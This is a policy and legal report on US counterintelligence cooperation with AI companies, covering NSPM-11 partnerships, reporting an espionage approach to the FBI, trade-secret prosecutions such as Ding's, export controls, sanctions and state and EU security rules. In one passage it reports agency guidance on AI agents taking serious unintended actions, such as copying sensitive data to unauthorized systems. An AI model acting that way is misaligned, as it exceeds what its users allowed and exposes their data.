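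### What section 4(c) of NSPM-11 offers

Section 4(c) of Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave four officials 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. They are the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, working through the AI Security Center. The White House text lists what the partnerships may include:

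- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses in AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies could not undertake alone
- better physical and cyber security at data centers
- technical support like that given to defense contractors

Vetting help may be the hardest of these for a company to get elsewhere. A private background check can confirm a degree or a criminal record, but it cannot show whether an applicant appears in intelligence reports. The joint research would meet a need that Gekker and colleagues' specialists also identified.

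Both companies and agencies can decline to do any of this. The memorandum lists only what partnerships "may include" and depends on funding from Congress. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it, so a startup whose request for help went unanswered could not sue to enforce it.

Trump addressed the memorandum to the FBI director, among others, but section 4(c) gives the bureau no role. The FBI can still work with AI companies under its ordinary powers, and it helped write the September advisory on distillation. But a company could have a partnership that covers vetting and data centers and does not include the FBI, which would investigate a spy on the company's staff. The memorandum requires agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". Recent orders on quantum computing, by contrast, gave the FBI and the intelligence agencies the job of protecting that research.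 Defense One noted in July that the White House had not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI.

Section 3(b) of the memorandum may also make companies more cautious. Under it, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that suppliers must not be able to switch off a system the military depends on. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, so a company that had lost its contracts could still receive warnings, but only under a temporary exception.

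The background is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms against using its models in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, described the memorandum as pairing contracts and security partnerships with penalties. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, thought its main problem was the gap between its words and what people believe the administration will do. Companies that expect to face the government in court may share less with it about their weaknesses.

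### What the agencies have set up since June

The NSA's most visible contacts with AI companies have been about using their models. In August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said "We want access to all the models" and reported many conversations with frontier companies (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). He did not name the companies or say whether any had shared an unreleased model.

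A separate executive order in June directed the NSA director to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can volunteer to give the government access up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of the classified test that decides the label. Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group Abundance Institute, complained that a company can neither see the test nor contest it.

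On October 20 the NSA's center, CAISSI, CISA and others published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take serious actions their users did not intend. One example is an agent copying sensitive data to unauthorized systems (NSA, 2026). Although the guidance isn't about spies, a company that learned to detect and contain such copying would also be better prepared for a human thief.

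Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and others. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, and its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported that after its first meeting the force had committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible place in the force.

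The intelligence agencies are also reorganizing. The CIA has opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for companies that support its missions. The NSA plans a mission center for AI that should be fully running in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). The White House has announced Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate information sharing about software flaws, according to a brief mention in a law firm's hearing summary, *AI, Cybersecurity, And The Expanding Threat Landscape*.

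None of these announcements describes a vetting arrangement or joint exercise with a named company. Such arrangements or exercises may exist in secret, but a startup seeking the help described in section 4(c) would still have trouble finding out whom to ask.

### A worked example: an engineer reports a consulting offer

Suppose a consulting firm abroad messages an engineer at a 300-person AI company with no security clearance and pays her $1,500 for a two-page paper on trends in AI chips. Three weeks later, it offers her $5,000 for an account of how her company schedules its training runs. She doesn't answer, and reports the offer to the security manager the next morning.

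The manager should start by thanking her. She has taken money and may fear for her job, and if the company punishes her, other employees will keep quiet about similar offers. The manager asks her not to reply, block the sender or delete anything. Only a few people need to know, such as a lawyer, one executive and someone who can search the logs.

They then find out what the paper contained, what she can access, and whether the firm has written to anyone else's work address. If she works directly with model weights, the company may limit that access for a while and tell her why.

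The firm may be harmless, since market researchers routinely pay specialists for interviews. The company cannot determine this by itself, but a request for confidential information from a firm nobody can identify is enough reason to call the FBI.

The company should talk to a lawyer the same day. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Discusses FBI Warning of AI-Enabled Trade Secret Threats* (2026), argues that involving counsel quickly can be critical to preventing an irreversible loss of technology. The company's lawyer represents the company, not the engineer, and must tell her so before asking questions. Her interests may differ from the company's, particularly if she sent more than she admits, so the company might offer to pay for her own lawyer. The company's lawyer also checks whether the paper included controlled technology. If it did, the company must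 decide whether to disclose a possible export violation to the Commerce Department.

The first call should go to the private-sector coordinator at the local FBI field office. The FBI also takes tips online, but a web form doesn't give the company a person to call back. In a few minutes, the caller can explain who made the offer, what the firm asked for, what the engineer sent and what she can access. The caller doesn't need to describe the secrets themselves. Phoning is safer than arranging the call over company email or chat, which an intruder might be reading. If someone calls back claiming to be an agent, the company should check by calling the office's published number.

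Meanwhile the company preserves the evidence. It saves the original messages with their technical details, the payment records, and copies of the firm's website and online profiles, which the firm may take down once it suspects something. It suspends any automatic deletion of access logs and keeps a record of who has handled each item. The engineer's personal accounts and phone belong to her, so the company needs her consent to copy anything from them. Nobody should open the firm's attachments or contact the firm to find out more.

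### After the FBI takes an interest

Agents will probably want to interview the engineer. The interview is voluntary, and she can bring a lawyer or stop at any time. Lying to a federal agent is a crime even when the person is not under oath, so she should say when she doesn't remember. The agents will want to know how the firm found her, what she told it about herself and how it paid her. The company can prepare her for the interview, but it must not tell her what to say or forbid her to talk, because either could look like obstruction.

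The FBI may ask her to stay in contact with the firm under its direction. Further messages might reveal what the firm wants, who pays it and whom else it is approaching. Cutting off contact would protect the company sooner but might leave the firm free to try someone else.

The decision belongs to both the engineer and the company, and either can refuse. The company should agree to this only if:

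- the engineer volunteers, with independent legal advice, and can stop when she likes
- she sends no real secrets, and the company approves any document she passes on
- she has no access to the weights or training code while the contact lasts
- the FBI names an agent she can reach at any hour and agrees to a date for reviewing the plan

The FBI may not put all this in writing. A company shouldn't run such an operation on its own, because it could endanger the employee, spoil the evidence and interfere with an investigation it doesn't know about.

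The company will learn much less from the FBI than the FBI learns from it. Agents can describe common tactics, give a security briefing and sometimes supply names or web addresses to search for. They usually cannot reveal secret sources, say which other companies the firm has approached, or confirm that one of the company's own employees is under investigation. An agency sometimes lets an executive see classified information for a single briefing, but the executive can't share it with the staff who run the network.

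Government officials face similar barriers. Mike Sena, who represents the centers where state and federal agencies pool intelligence, told the House Intelligence Committee in July that secrecy rules, unconnected databases and slow security clearances hinder intelligence sharing with state and local partners, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn China expanding espionage, cyber operations targeting American states*.

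Many such cases would end quietly. The agents may conclude that the firm is a legitimate research firm or an ordinary fraud. They may pass a warning to other companies, or a networking site may remove the firm's profiles. US agents cannot simply arrest an intelligence officer abroad who is behind the offer, though the government may respond with sanctions or charges. The company may never hear how the case ended.

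A case can move much faster at first when the suspect is in the United States. Agents arrested the OpenAI engineer within about two weeks of the company finding the recording device. A prosecution can still take years. A court sentenced Linwei Ding 33 months after Google first questioned him.

### Legal protection for shared information

The main statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious server or a sample of an attacker's code. Companies that follow its rules keep their trade-secret rights and legal privileges in what they share, and the public cannot get the material through freedom-of-information requests. Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law.

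The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing, but reports to the government generally get this protection only if they are sent through the channel that CISA operates. A report made directly to an FBI agent gets the Act's other protections but not the protection from lawsuits.

This law does little for the company in the example. A web address that delivers malicious software counts as an indicator, but an offer of paid consulting and the engineer's account of it do not. It is also unclear whether the law covers lists of accounts that a company suspects of distillation when no one has broken into its systems. The House testimony points to the same gap, since Sena asked Congress for a national framework for sharing counterintelligence information.

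Even the protection for indicators has been unreliable. The Act expired on September 30, 2025, at the end of its ten-year term, and Congress revived it that November, but only until January 30, 2026. With renewals that short, a company's lawyer should check whether the Act is in force on the day the company shares anything.

Older laws protect people and companies that share information with the government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime, so a non-disclosure agreement cannot stop an engineer from making such a report to the FBI. A trade secret doesn't lose its protection just because someone gives it to prosecutors in an economic espionage or trade-secret case. Federal employees who disclose a company's confidential business information without permission commit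 a crime, and freedom-of-information law exempts such information from release.

Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives the government a document protected by legal privilege can no longer use that privilege to withhold it from others, including people suing the company. The company should therefore keep its lawyer's internal report to itself, and it can give the FBI the facts separately.

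### What a company gains and gives up

The company mainly wants context from the FBI. Suppose a foreign service approaches two engineers at each of ten AI companies, and each engineer has a one-in-four chance of reporting it. Each company has a 56% chance of hearing nothing. If all ten pass on what they hear, the FBI can expect five reports, and the chance that it gets none is about 0.3%. It can then warn the companies that heard nothing. Most of the benefit of sharing a report goes to other companies, which helps explain why some would rather deal with an approach themselves.

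A company may also get technical help against attackers it could not stop alone. In early December the Financial Times reported, citing security reviews, that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Anthropic said that RAND did the assessments without access to its systems. An agency working inside a company's network could test such assessments directly, though the company would have to reveal everything an attacker would want to know.

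Companies that cooperate can lose some control over their own work. On December 6, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISSI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. The NSA then issued a public warning sooner than the companies had expected, and they welcomed it.

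VandeHei also reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. Much of this rests on unnamed sources. If it is right, an AI company that invites the NSA in for protection is giving access to an agency that can also delay its products. A company could reasonably accept the help and still ask, in writing, whether what the NSA's security advisers learn will reach the officials who test its models.

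If prosecutors bring charges, the defense can see much of the evidence and may argue that the company guarded its secrets badly, as Ding's lawyers did. The FBI may also ask a company to delay firing or suing a suspect. If an approach leads to a serious cyber incident, a publicly traded company must normally disclose it within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay for national security, and calling the FBI early makes it easier to ask for one.

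Privacy law limits what the company can give agents. It can generally share its own access logs, but US law restricts when it can voluntarily share the contents of customers' conversations with its models. Unless there is an emergency or the customer consents, the company should wait for a warrant or other legal order before sharing those contents. Staff in Europe have additional rights over data about them.

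Employees may also trust the company less. Foreign-born staff may fear that reporting an approach will lead to an investigation of themselves, and the failed prosecution of Anming Hu gives them reason to. Public pressure adds to the fear. Mint's *AI national security threat* reported in November that Humans First, which campaigns for AI oversight, had described foreign nationals at AI companies as a possible security threat. But some witnesses at a June hearing on Chinese economic espionage cautioned against broad anti-China measures, according to Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*.

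Before any incident, a company can tell its staff what it will pass to the FBI, when it will tell the person concerned, and that it will report conduct, not national origin. It should also say that it cannot promise how the FBI will use a report.

Slow feedback from agencies makes cooperation harder to sustain. An engineer who reports an approach and hears nothing for a year may not report the next one. The company can at least tell her what it did, such as blocking the addresses of the firm that approached her or warning her colleagues.

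### Whether the agencies can cope

On July 21, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats 25 years after the September 11 attacks. It was part of a yearlong bipartisan review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing*, 2026). The witnesses largely agreed that counterintelligence had not kept up. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's main intelligence service would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the counterterrorism effort after 2001 drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American companies.

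Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said many states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, argued that AI could help detect human spying operations. The witnesses were all former officials giving their judgment, so the hearing is better evidence of agreement among experts than of how many investigators the FBI can spare.

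The government has lost some of its capacity for this work. The administration disbanded a joint Justice and Commerce strike force against technology theft, according to six people cited by The New York Times. Ryan was still citing the strike force in May as a sign of growing cooperation with companies. A White House official told the newspaper that the administration had taken a series of enforcement and counterintelligence actions to protect American technology, IANS reported.

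CISA has lost many jobs and has not had a Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years. CAISI has no permanent leader either and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). RAND estimates that a leading intelligence service spends up to the same amount on a single standard operation.

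DCSA identified roughly 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information in fiscal year 2025. If these came from the 22,000 suspicious contacts reported to it, about one report in eight led to an identified attempt, compared with about one in twelve a year earlier. Contractors may have become better at choosing what to report, or they may have stopped reporting marginal cases that would have mattered, and the figures don't show which. The figures also cover companies that have to report. Most AI startups don't have to, so the FBI probably hears about a smaller share of the approaches made to them.

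Agencies also have to protect the information companies give them. On December 4, The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of breaching systems at several US agencies, including the FBI and the CIA, using an AI hacking tool called Artex. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the FBI system was the National Crime Information Center, the database police use to look up wanted people and stolen property. The CIA system was unclassified and used for analyzing public information, and a US official told the Associated Press that no classified information was involved.

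Investigators have not established whether the hackers got anything especially sensitive. In a November 13 alert, the FBI warned that intruders using Artex had sometimes gained high-level access to a network in under three hours, but it did not link the tool to the government breaches or to China. China's embassy called the allegations politically motivated disinformation. Trump played down the concern, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

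A company's report about a recruiter would not normally go into either system. But the reported breaches show that foreign spies can still reach information given to a government agency, and the laws against careless disclosure apply to officials, not hackers. A company can limit the risk by describing a sensitive file instead of sending a copy, meeting agents in person to discuss the most valuable projects, and keeping the originals until a prosecutor needs them.

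## Laws, prosecutions and sanctions against AI theft

US prosecutors usually charge suspects under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created separate crimes for stealing trade secrets to help a foreign government and for stealing them for commercial gain. Victims can also sue, and the government can restrict exports and impose sanctions. California, New York and the EU have adopted rules that put some of the burden of preventing theft on AI developers.

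### The two crimes in the Economic Espionage Act

Both sections are in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Each requires prosecutors to prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took, copied, received or passed it on, but the other elements differ.

| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands to gain | The thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one | The thief intends an economic benefit for anyone except the owner |
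| Harm to the owner | No proof needed | The thief intends or knows that the owner will suffer |
| Link to commerce | No proof needed | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Maximum for a person | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| Maximum fine for an organization | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

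Courts can go above these fines, up to twice the gain or loss from the crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

Both sections also cover altering or destroying a trade secret, so a saboteur who corrupted a company's secret training code could face charges without taking anything. The economic espionage offense fits sabotage better than the commercial theft offense because Congress meant "benefit" to a foreign government to include strategic and reputational gains, while commercial theft requires an economic benefit.

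In 2012 an appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who had copied trading code. The court found that the code lacked the link to commerce required by the federal law on trade secret theft, because the bank used it internally and never meant to sell it. Congress amended the law the same year to cover secrets related to a service. Without that change, much of an AI company's training code might have fallen outside the law, since developers sell access to a model but not the code.

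Algorithmic insights are harder to fit into either crime. The Justice Department has argued that someone who memorizes a secret and later passes it on can be guilty, but it accepts that the Act doesn't cover skills an employee developed lawfully. An engineer who joins a rival and avoids a training method that failed at their previous company may be using a stolen secret or ordinary experience. Without copied files, prosecutors would struggle to show which it was.

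### "Reasonable measures" and weak security

Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has value because others don't know it. Judges look at whether the company used confidentiality agreements, told staff what was secret, limited access to those who needed it and controlled entry to its buildings. The standard is not strict. In a case about Goodyear's tire-making machines, an appeals court accepted a fence, a security checkpoint, confidentiality agreements and a ban on photographs. The court added that a company need not keep its own employees and suppliers "in the dark" about machines they use.

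Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose theft convictions stand, built much of his defense on this test. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. They also called the company's confidentiality labels incoherent.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) says Google limited the secrets Ding was accused of stealing to employees whose jobs related to them, logged file transfers and restricted network access for staff traveling in China. Google also had an "Impossible Location Signal", an alert for when an employee's login and office badge appeared in different places. The indictment does not say whether the alert went off when a colleague scanned Ding's badge in California while he was in China. Google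 reviewed the camera footage about three weeks after the last scan. The jury accepted that Google's measures were reasonable, so a company can meet the legal standard even if its security fails to stop a theft.

A 20-person startup could fail the test if every employee can download the model weights, nobody has signed a confidentiality agreement and the company keeps no access logs. A defense lawyer could argue that the company never treated the weights as a secret. Without logs, prosecutors would also be unable to show who copied what. Inconsistent labels help a defendant who claims not to have known that a file was confidential, because courts require at least some knowledge that the information was proprietary.

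Agreements, labels and logs cost little and would help a startup win a lawsuit, so it should have them even if it can't afford defenses against an intelligence service.

### Proving benefit to a foreign government

Prosecutors who charge economic espionage must connect the theft to a foreign government. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a foreign company meets this requirement only if a government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it, so a private startup in Shanghai normally doesn't qualify.

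A foreign government need not have ordered the theft. Before Ding's trial, his lawyers argued that the charge required a foreign state to have sponsored or coordinated it. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument and also refused to read the law as requiring the thief to have handed anything over.

The espionage counts failed because the evidence that Ding intended to benefit China dated from after the main run of copying. The earliest item the indictment cites for that intent is a presentation from November 17, 2023, more than six months after that copying ended. The earliest such evidence at trial was from that September. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that a prosecutor argued at a hearing that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies since May 2022. Chhabria called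 it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent in the spring from what he did in the autumn.

Prosecutors might have avoided the gap by telling the jury that Ding committed a theft when he downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, while he was applying to a Chinese talent program. They did not, and Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said they "could have cured it with a few sentences". Prosecutors can avoid this mistake in future cases, and the Justice Department's appeal may yet change the result. The larger difficulty is that someone who steals to start a business may think of the state as a customer only after the theft.

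Another obstacle is that even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof of intent, as lawyers Christine Adams and Tony Brown observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026). Chhabria found Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Cases with a clearer state connection have ended differently. Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer arrested in Belgium and extradited, was sentenced to 20 years in prison in November 2022 for economic espionage and related crimes, according to UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023). In a separate case, a jury convicted the General Electric engineer Xiaoqing Zheng of conspiring to commit economic espionage but acquitted him on four counts and could not agree on seven. He was sentenced to two years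 in prison.

Britain's National Security Act 2023 sets a slightly lower bar. A person who steals a trade secret for a foreign power can be guilty if they ought reasonably to have known whom they were working for. That would help prosecute an engineer who ignored obvious signs that a consulting firm was a front for a foreign power. It would not have helped in Ding's case, where nobody showed that he was working for a government.

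### Civil lawsuits

Since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company has been able to sue in federal court over a stolen trade secret. It has to show only that theft is more likely than not, and it doesn't have to allege that a foreign government was involved. It can ask for damages, which the court may double if the theft was deliberate, and for an order to stop using the secret. In rare cases a judge will order the seizure of stolen material before the defendant knows about the suit.

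The difference in proof matters. After the fitness-tracker company Jawbone accused former staff of taking secrets to its rival Fitbit, prosecutors charged some of them. A jury acquitted the first defendant to stand trial of all six counts, according to Winston & Strawn's *Jury Acquits Ex-Jawbone Employee of Trade Secret Theft* (2020).

Lawsuits can also reach conduct abroad when part of the theft happened in the United States. Motorola sued Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had hired Motorola engineers in Malaysia and used Motorola's code. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed Motorola to recover profits from Hytera's sales around the world. Hytera sold radios in the United States and defended the case there, but a company with no American sales or assets could ignore such a judgment. An intelligence service would not be a realistic defendant.

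### Export controls

Prosecutors can bring export control charges even if a company didn't protect its secrets properly. They have to prove that someone willfully sent controlled technology abroad, or showed it to certain foreign nationals, without a required license. The maximum sentence is 20 years, longer than for economic espionage.

U.S. export rules cover chips and chipmaking technology more clearly than models. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. A November 2026 U.S. rule on overseas data centers limits Chinese firms' access to computing power instead.

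The Commerce Department can also put a foreign organization on its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to send it American technology. A committee of several departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only unanimously, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office. This lets a single department block a removal. CyberScoop reported that in one round of listings, the government said it would presume against granting licenses for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

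License requirements and listings protect AI companies indirectly. They limit the chips a thief can get, which makes a stolen method less useful, but they don't recover the method itself. Recent prosecutions have concentrated on hardware. US authorities have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

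### Sanctions for trade-secret theft

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on January 5, 2023, lets the government sanction foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The State Department first used it on February 24, 2026, when it sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian; his company Matrix, a broker of hacking tools that trades as Operation Zero; and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). US officials accused the network of obtaining and reselling tools stolen from an American company.

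Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* reports that the Treasury Department acted against the same network under an older executive order on cyberattacks. The Treasury measures also covered people and companies the State Department had not named.

The United States then sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four other Chinese firms in October. The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft on or after January 5, 2023, the date the law took effect. Ding did most of his year of copying before that date.

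The October case shows why the government likes this tool. Officials did not have to convince a jury or prove that Beijing would gain, which prosecutors had failed to do two months earlier. Targets also have less chance to answer the evidence before the penalty takes effect. MiraclePlus, the Chinese startup investor, said it had received no warning.

Prosecutors said in the indictment that Ding signed over 7% of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate in exchange for investment capital, but MiraclePlus denies investing. Both statements could be true if no money changed hands. The sanctions can hurt MiraclePlus, which has backed companies now considering listing in Hong Kong, but they can do little to Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers had already described as defunct.

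### The Strike Force and the Super Intelligence Task Force

In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop adversaries from illegally acquiring sensitive technology. It brought together the FBI, Homeland Security investigators, export-control officials and 14 US attorneys' offices, according to MeriTalk's *Justice, Commerce Security Leaders to Head New Tech Strike Force*. By the end of 2024 it had brought charges in 25 cases, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat as tech-theft strike force* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Most of its work concerned illegal exports, so the total doesn't show how many cases involved AI theft.

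The Trump administration has since reportedly disbanded the team of investigators, and the Times concluded that the administration had shown little interest in the problem. The White House defends its record, and the two rounds of sanctions support that defense, but they do not replace the investigators.

On November 5, 2026, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. The task force will coordinate the department's AI cases, recommend priorities, write guidance on prosecutions and corporate compliance, and work with the government-wide Super Intelligence Force. Attorney General Todd Blanche said it would help keep bad actors from manipulating critical AI technology.

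When the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before they open or resolve an AI case. National Law Review warned that this tends to slow investigations. But Blanche's memo lets prosecutors skip the notice when evidence or public safety is at risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) was skeptical of the task force's name and leaders.

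A more practical concern is that the task force covers everything from foreign spying to AI-assisted fraud, and all its listed members are from the Justice Department. The Strike Force, by contrast, had Commerce's export investigators working with Justice on the same cases. Nobody has yet announced a prosecution resulting from the new task force's work.

The foreign-agent registration law can be used to charge people who work secretly for foreign states. In February 2025, then-Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal cases under that law to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to NBC News' *Bondi ends FBI effort to combat foreign influence in US politics*. Former officials criticized the order. The limit would probably still allow charges against an engineer who passed secrets to an intelligence officer.

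### What the law requires of developers

Trade-secret law encourages companies to protect their models but does not require it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act impose duties on developers of the most powerful models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
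| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Protecting weights | Publish and follow a framework that describes how the company secures unreleased weights | Largely the same as California | Provide adequate cybersecurity; under the code, name the expected attackers and adopt measures to stop them |
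| Reporting stolen weights | Within 15 days, if the theft led to death or injury | Within 72 hours, on similar terms | Under the code, within five days of learning of a serious breach |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

The framework requirement in California's SB 53 applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a startup below that threshold is exempt however valuable its model. Developers above it must describe their security, but the law sets no minimum level. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53.

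The EU goes further. Companies that follow its code of practice must plan for non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers they expect. A frontier developer that has warned its staff about foreign spies would struggle to argue that it does not expect them. The code also calls for a secure register of the places where weights are stored, and its protections apply until the company deletes or publishes the weights. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the AI Act.

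None of the three sets of rules gives algorithmic insights the same protection as weights, even though a stolen method may be worth more. In a trade-secret case, a company that follows its published security framework has good evidence that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, while a company that ignores its framework makes it easy for the defense to argue that it did not.

The future of the state laws is uncertain because the Trump administration wants fewer of them. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), Bondi set up a unit to challenge state AI laws, quoting President Trump's complaint about 50 different regulatory regimes. That unit is now part of the Super Intelligence Task Force, which therefore coordinates both cases against foreign thieves and challenges to state laws, some of which require developers to guard against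 such theft.

### Whether punishment deters

Punishment is most likely to deter an employee who plans to stay in the United States. On top of his prison term, Ding received a $25,000 fine and two years of supervision, and he may face deportation. His lawyers argued that the publicity was enough to discourage others, but Chhabria disagreed.

Courts in Taiwan and South Korea have been harsher, with sentences of up to ten years in the chipmaking cases. No study shows that these sentences reduced theft, and the chance of being caught probably matters as much as the length of the sentence. If an engineer expects a one-in-ten chance of being caught and a year in prison if caught, the expected sentence is about five weeks, which may look small next to an executive's salary and shares in a new company.

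Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people who benefit are overseas. A company that avoided $50 million of research by using a stolen secret could in theory face a fine of $150 million, but US courts can collect it only from assets within their reach. Sanctions work better on firms that want dollars, American customers or foreign investors. MiraclePlus's efforts to get off the list suggest that it feels the pressure, and other investors now have a reason to ask founders where their technology came from. The Associated Press reported that China has promised "necessary measures" in response, which may hurt American companies.

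Laws, prosecutions and sanctions pose little threat to foreign intelligence services. Their officers can avoid countries that would extradite them, and their governments do not need permission to use what they steal. An indictment can still expose an officer's methods and make future travel risky, but any stolen model weights remain usable.

Law enforcement can do more before the information leaves. According to prosecutors, Ding had secretly booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024. Google collected his laptop and phone on January 4, and FBI agents searched his home and seized his other devices on January 6. But the first files had been in his personal cloud account since May 2022, and he had spent five months in China in the meantime. His lawyers told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, but he could have passed them on more than a year before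 the search.
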